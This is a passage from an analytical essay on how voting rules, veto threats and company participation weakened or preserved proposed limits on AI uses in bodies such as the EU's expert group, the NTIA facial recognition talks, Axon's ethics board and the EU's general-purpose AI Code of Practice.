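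His main European example was the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world market prices. The policy led to growing surpluses, and its subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting unit) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Governments still made only modest reforms.

A consensus rule makes change harder, which would help anyone defending an existing red line. Under the international convention on trade in endangered species, it takes a two-thirds majority to add a species to the list with a complete trade ban or to remove one from it. Just over a third of the votes can therefore keep a species on the list. If removal required consensus, a single vote would be enough.

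A consensus rule protects a draft ban only if the committee keeps the draft text until everyone agrees to change it. If the committee instead keeps only the sentences that nobody disputes, one objection removes the ban. The person drafting the text may be able to choose between these conventions without a vote.

The order of decisions can also matter. Hovi and Sprinz consider two parties who disagree about which of two reforms is better but prefer either to none. Suppose one committee member wants a ban and another wants a condition. If the chair puts the ban forward first, the second member can reject it, knowing that the first will then accept the condition rather than get neither. If the condition comes first, the member who wants a ban can reject it and get the ban. The option that comes last wins as long as nobody can bring back a rejected one, so this advantage disappears in a committee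 that reopens old text at every meeting.

### Threats to leave

Scharpf distinguishes three styles of decision-making. In problem solving, members put a common goal first. In bargaining, each member accepts only a deal that leaves it no worse off than having no agreement. In confrontation, members try to force the others to give way. He treats the threat to leave as a tool of confrontation. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both used the possibility of leaving the European Community to win significant policy changes. Scharpf adds that the same threat would have been less credible from a country with a larger economic stake in the Community.

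In an expert group, a member's threat to leave is credible if it would be better off outside than as a signatory to the ban. The others will give in if they would rather lose the ban than the member. A company that walks out of an advisory body gives up a seat and some influence, but it is still subject to any law that follows. The committee can no longer say that industry supports its text, and that support may be why the government invited companies.

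The ultimatum that Metzinger described would fit this logic. However, few companies would want to explain publicly that they had left a committee because it wanted to forbid the scoring of citizens, so threatening to leave is safer for them in a closed meeting. Academics and civil society groups can also threaten to leave, and the HLEG's dispute over long-term risks suggests that some did.

The other members could try to offer the objector something in return for agreement. Scharpf found that package deals and side payments were typical where many parties had vetoes, but that they fail when nobody can measure or predict the losses. Agreement is especially hard when a policy causes definite losses but its benefits are diffuse and uncertain. Bans on AI uses often have this problem, because a company can name the product it would lose but nobody can name the people the ban would protect. An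 advisory committee also has no money to offer, so its members mostly trade concessions on wording.

### Words that everyone can sign

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends such agreements for AI policy and credits them with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

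A red line can survive a consensus rule even if members disagree about the reasons for it. For example, one member may oppose social scoring because it violates human dignity, and another because the scores are unreliable. They can ban it together without deciding which reason is better.

A consensus rule can weaken a prohibition when members agree on a value without specifying what action it requires. *Bridging the Gap* gives the example that AI developers "should ensure responsible AI development", which everyone can accept because it requires nothing specific. The paper describes this as the worst of both worlds, since it discourages members from discussing their differences and still produces no policy. It recommends tying agreements to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

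Vague wording can also make a text look stronger than it is. A software company and a civil liberties group could both sign the statement "Harmful surveillance is unacceptable" and then disagree about which systems it prohibits. Whoever interprets the statement later will have to make that decision, which the committee avoided.

### When unanimity makes a ban easier to pass

*Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, models a case in which unanimity has the opposite effect. Each juror holds some private evidence about a defendant. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that if their vote matters, the others must have seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict too. When all jurors think this way, they can convict someone on weak evidence.

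The same model can describe a committee voting on a ban. For example, a committee might have 12 members who each receive one private indication of whether a use is dangerous enough to forbid, and each indication is right 80 percent of the time. Before receiving these indications, the members consider both answers equally likely, and they think an unjustified ban is as bad as a missing one. Under a simple majority rule, they would adopt an unjustified ban about 0.4 percent of the time and miss a justified one about 2 percent of the time.

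If the vote must be unanimous, a member whose own evidence is against the ban would still vote for it about 81 percent of the time. The committee would then adopt an unjustified ban in 14 percent of cases and fail to adopt a justified one in 37 percent. A larger committee would not remove the problem, because in the model the risk of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows under every voting threshold except unanimity.

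These results depend on members wanting the same thing, holding different evidence and voting without sharing it. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) responded with a model that includes mistrials and communication between jurors. If members can talk before voting and are willing to share what they know, they don't have to guess at each other's evidence.

The result also applies poorly to conflicts of interest. A company that would lose a product under a ban has no reason to change its mind just because 51 other members support the ban. The model best fits a quick or secret ballot on a narrow factual question, such as whether test results show that an AI model is dangerous. The HLEG argued about its text for months, so the veto and the threat to leave are more plausible explanations for what happened there.

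### The case for consensus

Consensus has advantages for a red line. If companies and their critics endorse the same ban, opponents will find it hard to dismiss as the demand of one side. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. Companies that have accepted a ban may also be more willing to obey it, which matters in AI because most of the absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded specify no way to detect a breach.

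A consensus rule also protects members from a narrow majority. In a group of 52, 27 members could adopt a text that the other 25 reject, and a small change in membership could reverse the decision. Unanimity can preserve a limit that a strong coalition wants to weaken. At the EU's treaty talks of 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by Britain tried to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice but failed because every government had to agree.

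Supporters also argue that consensus brings out information. A majority can stop listening once it has enough votes, but a group that needs the last objector's agreement has to find out what the objection is. Companies often know things about their systems that other members do not. However, *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports Feddersen's comment that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

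The main philosophical objection to consensus is that it hides what members believe. Dang argues that a group looking for a text everyone can accept tends to settle on the lowest common denominator, leaving out minority views and the reasons behind them. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the members nearly all agreed or were far apart.

Unanimity may be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* models panels of judges that an outside interest may have captured, and finds that honest and captured panels are hardest to tell apart when all their members agree. The paper uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. By the same reasoning, a unanimous recommendation against banning an AI use is weaker evidence if one interest could have influenced the whole committee.

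The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a group's conclusion deserves trust because of the quality of the discussion behind it, and that the discussion is better when the others have to take a minority seriously. Demanding unanimity undermines that discussion because it encourages members to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore still think it is worth seeking consensus on the group's stated position, as long as members can accept that position without personally believing it and the group reports honestly how far they disagree. The HLEG let critics such as Metzinger sign on roughly those terms, but its final guidelines did not report the dispute over forbidden uses.

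## What happened to prohibitions in other AI bodies with company members?

The HLEG is a single case, and other bodies may behave differently. Four American bodies offer a comparison: the US Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition, the Partnership on AI, the National Security Commission on AI, and the ethics board of the police supplier Axon. Companies or their employees took part in all of them, though the Axon board's only role was to advise the company that set it up. All four attracted public criticism, so they are a poor guide to how often limits fail, but they can be used to check whether limits fail in the way Metzinger described, with companies removing a prohibition from a draft.

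### Facial recognition and consent

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, announced talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the talks aimed to produce a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" that would apply the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Obama White House. Companies would be free to ignore the code, but regulators could enforce it against any company that had publicly promised to comply. Trade associations, companies, and privacy and consumer groups took part and sought consensus on drafts they wrote themselves.

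The privacy groups wanted to require opt-in consent, so that a company would need a person's permission before identifying them by their face. This is a condition on the five-step scale, but in some places it would work almost like a ban, because a shop with a camera in its window cannot get every passer-by's permission first.

On 16 June 2015, after 16 months of talks, nine advocates walked out. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they reported that industry participants could not agree on any concrete scenario in which a company should need permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on a much narrower case, in which a company that people have never heard of tracks them along a public street and identifies them by name.

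Some companies were less opposed to consent than their representatives were. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, who signed the statement, said that some companies turned facial recognition on only if customers chose it. Computerworld's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition standards* quotes his complaint that the industry associations were "less protective of privacy than the companies they represent". If he was right, Underdal's law may have applied inside the associations before the talks began, because a trade association that avoids offending any of its members will defend the one with the most to lose.

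Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America blamed the incentives, writing in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no reason to accept anything that might constrain their current or future business. Where no law required consent, a failed negotiation left companies free to carry on. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, replied that participants had made a lot of progress despite their disagreements about consent, and that he still expected strong standards.

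After the advocates left, the remaining participants met in July 2015 and in March and June 2016, when, in NTIA's words, "a group of stakeholders came to consensus". Consensus is easier to reach once the objectors have gone. The walkout gave the privacy groups no leverage because the others could finish the document without them.

The result was NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, published in June 2016. Before using facial recognition, companies are "encouraged to consider" several factors, the first of which is "voluntary or involuntary enrollment", or whether the people in the database agreed to be there. The recommendations also encourage companies to let people control whether their face data goes to unaffiliated firms that don't already have it. The firmest wording is that companies "should take measures" to protect the data they collect.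 Security uses such as catching shoplifters are excluded, and so are all police and military uses. Each company decides how to carry out the recommendations.

On consent, the final text therefore amounts to a concern, one step below what the advocates had asked for. The document itself had also weakened, from the enforceable code that NTIA announced in 2013 to "general guidelines".

The list of meeting papers suggests that an industry proposal became the base text, though the only evidence is the titles, which is thin. In 2014 the International Biometrics Industry Association submitted "Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Biometric Use". A discussion draft from July 2015 and the final document have nearly the same title, whereas the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had called its rival proposal "An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition". If the trade association's paper was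 the base text, industry would have had the advantage of writing the next draft and deciding which comments to include, which may help explain the outcome.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, another trade association, welcomed the outcome in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* and said it had learned from a broad set of stakeholders. The privacy groups responded that commercial interests had dominated the talks and that the document's only merit was that it helped make the case for legislation. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reproduces their statement.

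The advocates were a party to the dispute, so their account of the meetings should be read with some caution. But the final text supports them on the main point, and Szabo acknowledged the disagreement about consent. The evidence that industry blocked the limit is stronger here than for the HLEG, where much depends on Metzinger's memory of closed meetings.

### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to discuss good practice with outsiders. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

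Access Now, which also had a seat on the HLEG, joined in 2019. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to accompany them. It resigned about a year later.

In its resignation letter, Access Now gave two main reasons for leaving the Partnership. First, it found that civil society had an ever smaller role there, and it had seen no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. Second, it wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It wrote that members' views differed too radically for the Partnership's publications to match that position.

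The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition for policymakers and the public, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. It apparently had no ban for companies to delete, and Access Now did not accuse any company of deleting one or of threatening to leave.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that the Partnership decided case by case whether to take a position, based on where it could have the most impact, and that it was not always best placed to do so. She said that consensus among such different members took time, and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined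 to name them, so this claim is hard to check.

The body's membership alone could explain why it took no position on facial recognition. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. A text endorsing a ban could not have satisfied all five members.

The Partnership did take a firm position against the use of pretrial risk assessment algorithms, which help courts decide whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Its founders were much better known for selling facial recognition than courtroom software. A body may find it easier to condemn a product that its most powerful members don't depend on, although two examples are not enough to establish this.

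Outsiders also can't tell who kept the Partnership from taking a position on facial recognition. Its staff wrote the policy papers, and the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed. A vendor may have objected, or the staff may have expected an objection and never drafted a proposal.

Two of the companies, Amazon and Microsoft, did accept a limit outside the Partnership. In June 2020, during the protests against police racism, each announced a moratorium on selling facial recognition to American police. This was weaker than a permanent ban but more than the Partnership had asked of them. Lyons did not claim credit for the moratoriums in her examples, and the timing suggests the protests mattered more than anything the companies had discussed as members.

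### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Its 15 commissioners included serving executives or researchers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. Senior members of congressional committees chose 12 commissioners and government departments chose three. The commissioners voted on their recommendations, so no company employee had a formal veto.

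Campaigners had been pressing governments to negotiate at the United Nations for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The commission rejected a ban both in the draft it discussed in January 2021 and in its final report that March, so the text did not soften between them.

The commissioners' reasons in the final report were that governments did not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, nobody had a reliable way to check compliance, and Russia and China would probably break any promise they made. The commission also argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. This position is a condition on the five-step scale. At the January meeting, Work also argued on humanitarian grounds that autonomous weapons might make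 fewer mistakes than soldiers in identifying targets, and so kill fewer people by accident.

The commission did support one categorical limit. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

A promise about nuclear launches is also hard to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether software has the authority to fire. Poor verification therefore cannot fully explain why the commission accepted the nuclear limit but rejected the one on autonomous weapons. A better explanation is that the nuclear limit required the United States to give up less. It already kept humans in charge of nuclear launches and would want to do so even if a rival cheated, whereas giving up autonomous weapons while others kept them could leave its forces at a disadvantage.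 The nuclear limit also did not threaten any business that the companies on the commission were known to want.

Critics objected that too many commissioners worked for companies that sold technology to the government. That concern is reasonable for the commission's advice on military AI spending, but it explains the position on weapons less well. American diplomats had opposed a ban at the UN for years, and Congress had asked the commission how to keep the country's lead in AI. A panel of retired generals with no industry ties might well have reached the same conclusion.

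### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes the Taser stun weapon and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It set up a board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy to advise it on the ethics of new products. The board could vote, but the company did not have to follow its advice.

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board advised the company not to put facial recognition on body cameras. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* quotes the board's conclusion that the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify" such use. The board wanted Axon to wait until facial recognition was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups.

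Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that the members also found problems with three uses that seemed less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people, and matching faces against a small "most wanted" list. Axon accepted the advice, which mattered because it supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies.

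The limit was never strictly a red line, because it would end once the technology met the board's test. Privacy International made a different objection, that facial recognition would turn a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance. More accurate software would not answer that objection and might make the surveillance more effective.

Three years later the board considered drones armed with Tasers. Axon proposed a narrow pilot program in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members voted eight to four against the proposal, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible program would need.

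On 2 June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, alongside cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) reported that if the Taser failed to stop an attacker, the drone could be rammed into them. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step its operating principles required.

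Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance and that the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They had known from the start that they could only advise, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but they could not accept the rush to announce the plan. One of the nine, Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had also signed the statement of the advocates who left the NTIA talks.

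MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith had defended the announcement as part of a public conversation about school safety. After the resignations he halted the project, but he called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's report of the same title. Friedman saw no emergency that could justify bypassing the board, since the drones were a couple of years away even on Axon's best timeline.

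The resignations had more effect than the vote, probably because they were public and embarrassing. They also removed most of the people who might have objected when Axon returned to facial recognition.

It did so on 2 December 2025, with a trial in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that the trial was "not a launch" but early field research. He promised human review of every possible match and said that Axon was using insights from its current advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

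About 50 officers wore the cameras, which compared faces with two police watch lists. One listed 6,341 people flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and the other listed 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. The officers did not learn of any matches during their shifts, because trained staff reviewed the results later. These details come from *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

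Matching faces against a list of wanted people was one of the uses the 2019 board had examined and found problematic. The Edmonton lists were also broader than a small "most wanted" list, since nine in ten people on them were listed because of a police flag rather than a serious warrant.

Whether Axon broke its earlier commitment depends on how one reads the board's two tests, accuracy and equal performance. Smith said that accuracy had improved. On equal performance, Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all facial recognition systems and can "disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", so by its own account the technology had not clearly passed. Axon can reply that a trial is the way to find out whether the technology passes, and that officers in the trial did not act on the matches. But the cameras still scanned members of the public,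 and Friedman complained that Axon had not published the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy.

Edmonton's police sent the provincial privacy commissioner their privacy risk assessment on the day they announced the trial. The commissioner warned that they did not have approval, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a fault stopped the matching for a week, and that the chair of the city's police commission expected a report before any further action. In April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

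In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon (2026) did not list facial recognition among the camera's features, but said the hardware would support AI tools the company had yet to develop.

### Do company researchers think differently about red lines?

If employers determined people's views, researchers at AI companies should be more hostile to red lines than researchers elsewhere. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

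Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and the sceptics worked for several kinds of employer. A researcher at a leading company said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another argued that any threshold set now might later look silly and block useful progress. A former company researcher also found fixed red lines too rigid, and a researcher at a nonprofit preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency.

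Company researchers and academics differed most clearly in how they expected the technology to develop. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research and discussed it regularly at work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff could therefore be even more worried than academics about the danger that a red line is supposed to prevent.

The study is too small to settle the question. The researchers invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort their answers into categories. They also defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response", so someone could accept a red line and still reject a ban.

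Even a large survey would not capture the effect of representing an employer. An anonymous researcher can endorse a limit freely, but a lobbyist in a negotiation has to follow instructions. In the NTIA talks, for example, trade associations opposed a consent rule that some of their members already followed. By contrast, Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI but did not represent it on Axon's board, and he was one of the nine members who resigned. Knowing who sent a committee's company employees, and whether their employer sells the product under discussion, may therefore be more informative than counting them.

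### Softened, never proposed or set aside

The table separates three ways a limit can fail. A committee can weaken it in the text, it can fail to get into the text, or the people it was meant to restrain can accept it and later set it aside.

| Proposed limit | What the body adopted | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before commercial facial recognition (NTIA talks) | Encouragement to consider whether enrolment is voluntary | Softened |
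| Ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance (Partnership on AI) | No position | Never proposed in a Partnership text |
| Global ban on autonomous weapons (National Security Commission) | Rejection in both draft and final report | Never proposed by the commission |
| Only humans may authorise nuclear use (National Security Commission) | Prohibition | Kept in the text |
| No facial recognition on body cameras until it is accurate and fair (Axon, 2019) | The board's full advice, which Axon accepted | Followed for six years, then set aside for a trial |
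| No pilot of Taser drones (Axon, 2022) | Advice against, by eight votes to four | Ignored, until resignations halted a larger plan |

Only the NTIA talks resemble the HLEG, and only imperfectly, because the HLEG softened a shared draft while the NTIA participants worked from competing proposals. The consent rule counts as softened if it is compared with what the advocates demanded. But if softening means weakening a shared draft, the rule belongs with the limits that never entered the text.

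The Partnership is the hardest case to judge because it left no drafts to compare. The National Security Commission at least rejected the weapons ban openly and gave reasons that others could dispute.

Axon's board did not weaken its advice on either subject. It did not need every member to agree, and in 2022 it adopted a firm recommendation over four dissenting votes. Its limits failed because the company could overrule them and because nobody outside Axon had the authority to decide when facial recognition had become accurate and fair enough to use.

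## Did the EU's later drafting bodies protect limits better?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's next major AI text, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in 2024 and 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on the drafts, and the experts decided which comments to include. The process did not require consensus, and no participant had a formal veto, but companies could refuse to sign the finished code.

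The code supplements the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

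### How the chairs wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

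A public consultation received 427 submissions before it closed in September 2024. The chairs also drew on a workshop for companies that develop models, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Companies therefore met the drafters before the first draft appeared in mid-November. The working groups discussed the draft from 18 to 21 November, and all participants met in a plenary on 22 November. Written comments were due by 28 November, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* (2024).

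The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Between drafts, the chairs held more company workshops and met national officials and members of the European Parliament. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final code, but the Commission did not release it until 10 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

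The chairs had only three weeks to turn the comments on the first draft into a second draft. They warned readers that they might not yet have reached some of the unchanged passages. The later changes are therefore better evidence of what they wanted.

### What changed between the drafts

The code's safety rules specify which risks companies should look for, how to test for them and how to decide whether to go ahead, but they do not forbid any named capability. The strongest rules therefore count as conditions on the five-step scale, and most of the changes made a condition easier or harder to meet.

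The treatment of discrimination changed most. Fortune reported that under the first draft, companies were to treat large-scale discrimination and large-scale disinformation as systemic risks. The second draft's compulsory list had five risks: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight. Other harms, such as privacy violations and child sexual abuse material, went on a second list that companies only had to consider.

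The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to the second list too. It required a company to assess a risk on that list only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The final text, published in July as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly restores the rule on discrimination, which had been weakened in March. Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, but every signatory must now compile a list of possible systemic risks that includes risks to fundamental rights. Signatories must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. Each company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic for its model.

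The chairs kept loss of control, the danger that humans could no longer direct or shut down a model, among the compulsory risks, alongside nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Six years earlier, the HLEG had cut its passage on long-term risks to a short paragraph.

The chairs justified the change on discrimination by arguing that other EU laws, including those on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, deal with such harms better. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, disagreed. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems rather than to the models inside them. The platform law's duty to assess risks covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law requires no assessment of rights.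 CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but became more prejudiced against it, suggesting that discrimination can grow with capability.

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides. It lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm, but it also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The chairs could narrow the compulsory list without plainly misreading the law, and their critics could fairly reply that lawmakers had included rights deliberately.

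The code became stricter on outside assessment. The second draft let a company release a model without it if the company had the expertise to test the model itself and could show that the model added no risk beyond those already on the market. The chairs explained that companies feared a de facto approval system, while other participants wanted compulsory testing. The third draft required outside assessment unless a model could be deemed sufficiently safe. CDT welcomed this but noted that assessors did not have to check whether the company had overlooked a risk.

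The final text keeps the rule on outside evaluation, with two exceptions. First, a company can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already accepted as safe. A new model that clearly outperforms the older one on the relevant tests does not qualify. Second, a company can skip it if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

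The rules on when companies must stop became stricter in the second draft and looser in the third. The second draft required companies to define an unacceptable level for every risk they identified, if possible on a scale that allowed comparison between companies, and to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed. In the third draft, the chairs made these levels compulsory only for the main list of risks. They dropped the common scale because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define their own levels. They also removed the numerical performance indicators, some of which they thought companies could game.

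The final wording on stopping is firmer. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. But each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office.

CDT wrote that the third draft effectively required companies to set red lines, though strictly speaking these are conditions. The draft's copyright section did contain a flat prohibition, in which companies promised not to circumvent paywalls when collecting training data. That rule limits how a company gathers data, not what its AI can do or what people may use it for.

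| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Condition: every signatory must assess it | Between condition and concern: assess it only if foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Condition: consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Outside assessment before release | Condition, for models that may add new risk or that the company cannot test | Condition, unless the model is sufficiently safe | Condition, with two exceptions |
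| Stopping at unacceptable risk | Condition: define the level for every identified risk and describe when to stop | Condition: levels compulsory for the main risks only | Condition: proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |

### Did privileged access change the text?

While the chairs were finishing the code, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on insider interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to weaken the code.

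The evidence of unequal access is strong. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the promised minutes never arrived. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis.

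Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told the groups there would be only minor changes from then on. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had presented these extra workshops as a chance for "more targeted interactions".

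Google complained to the Commission that the imbalance ran the other way, with other participants heavily outnumbering model developers. It was right about the numbers, but a seat in a crowded plenary gives less influence than a meeting with the people who write the text. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

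The investigators also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. The second firm belonged to Accenture, a consultancy that works with several model developers, and the third was a think tank with Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Sources said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, though nobody has shown that they slanted a summary.

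It is harder to prove that access changed the text. The investigators' best example is discrimination. In confidential papers for national governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the third draft then made it one. The timing is consistent with lobbying, but so are other explanations. The chairs gave a legal reason for the change, and the AI Office had already suggested in the second draft that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines. The Commission also wanted lighter rules. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden".

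The chairs' own notes are better evidence. In the second draft, they reported that companies worried about sending a safety report to the AI Office, because this might suggest that they needed approval before release. The chairs responded by making the report due only on the day of release. By their own account, then, objections from companies changed this rule. The chairs do not say whether the companies raised the point in a workshop or in the survey open to everyone, so the note does not show that the workshops gave companies this influence.

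Companies did not win every dispute. A source at a nonprofit told the investigators that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but the duty to allow it became stronger. Companies also did not all want the same things. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was on the list for the company workshops, complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft reduced transparency and so disadvantaged smaller organisations.

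### The lawmakers' protest

On 25 March 2025, a group of current and former members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft. In the letter, which Fortune published, they argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks that companies must assess. They wrote that using a code of practice to narrow a law that Parliament and governments had agreed was "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

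A spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and reserve its position until it saw the final draft. Schaake responded more warmly, praising the letter's comments on the law's scope, noting its suggestions for better wording and saying that the chairs looked forward to further discussion. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent it and came away hopeful. The Commission did not reply to the lobbying investigators before they published.

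The July text restored part of what the lawmakers wanted. As with the Google and Microsoft papers, the timing alone does not prove that the letter caused the change, especially since civil society groups had made the same demand. But the chairs could make the change without Google's or Microsoft's agreement, whereas under a consensus rule either company could have blocked it.

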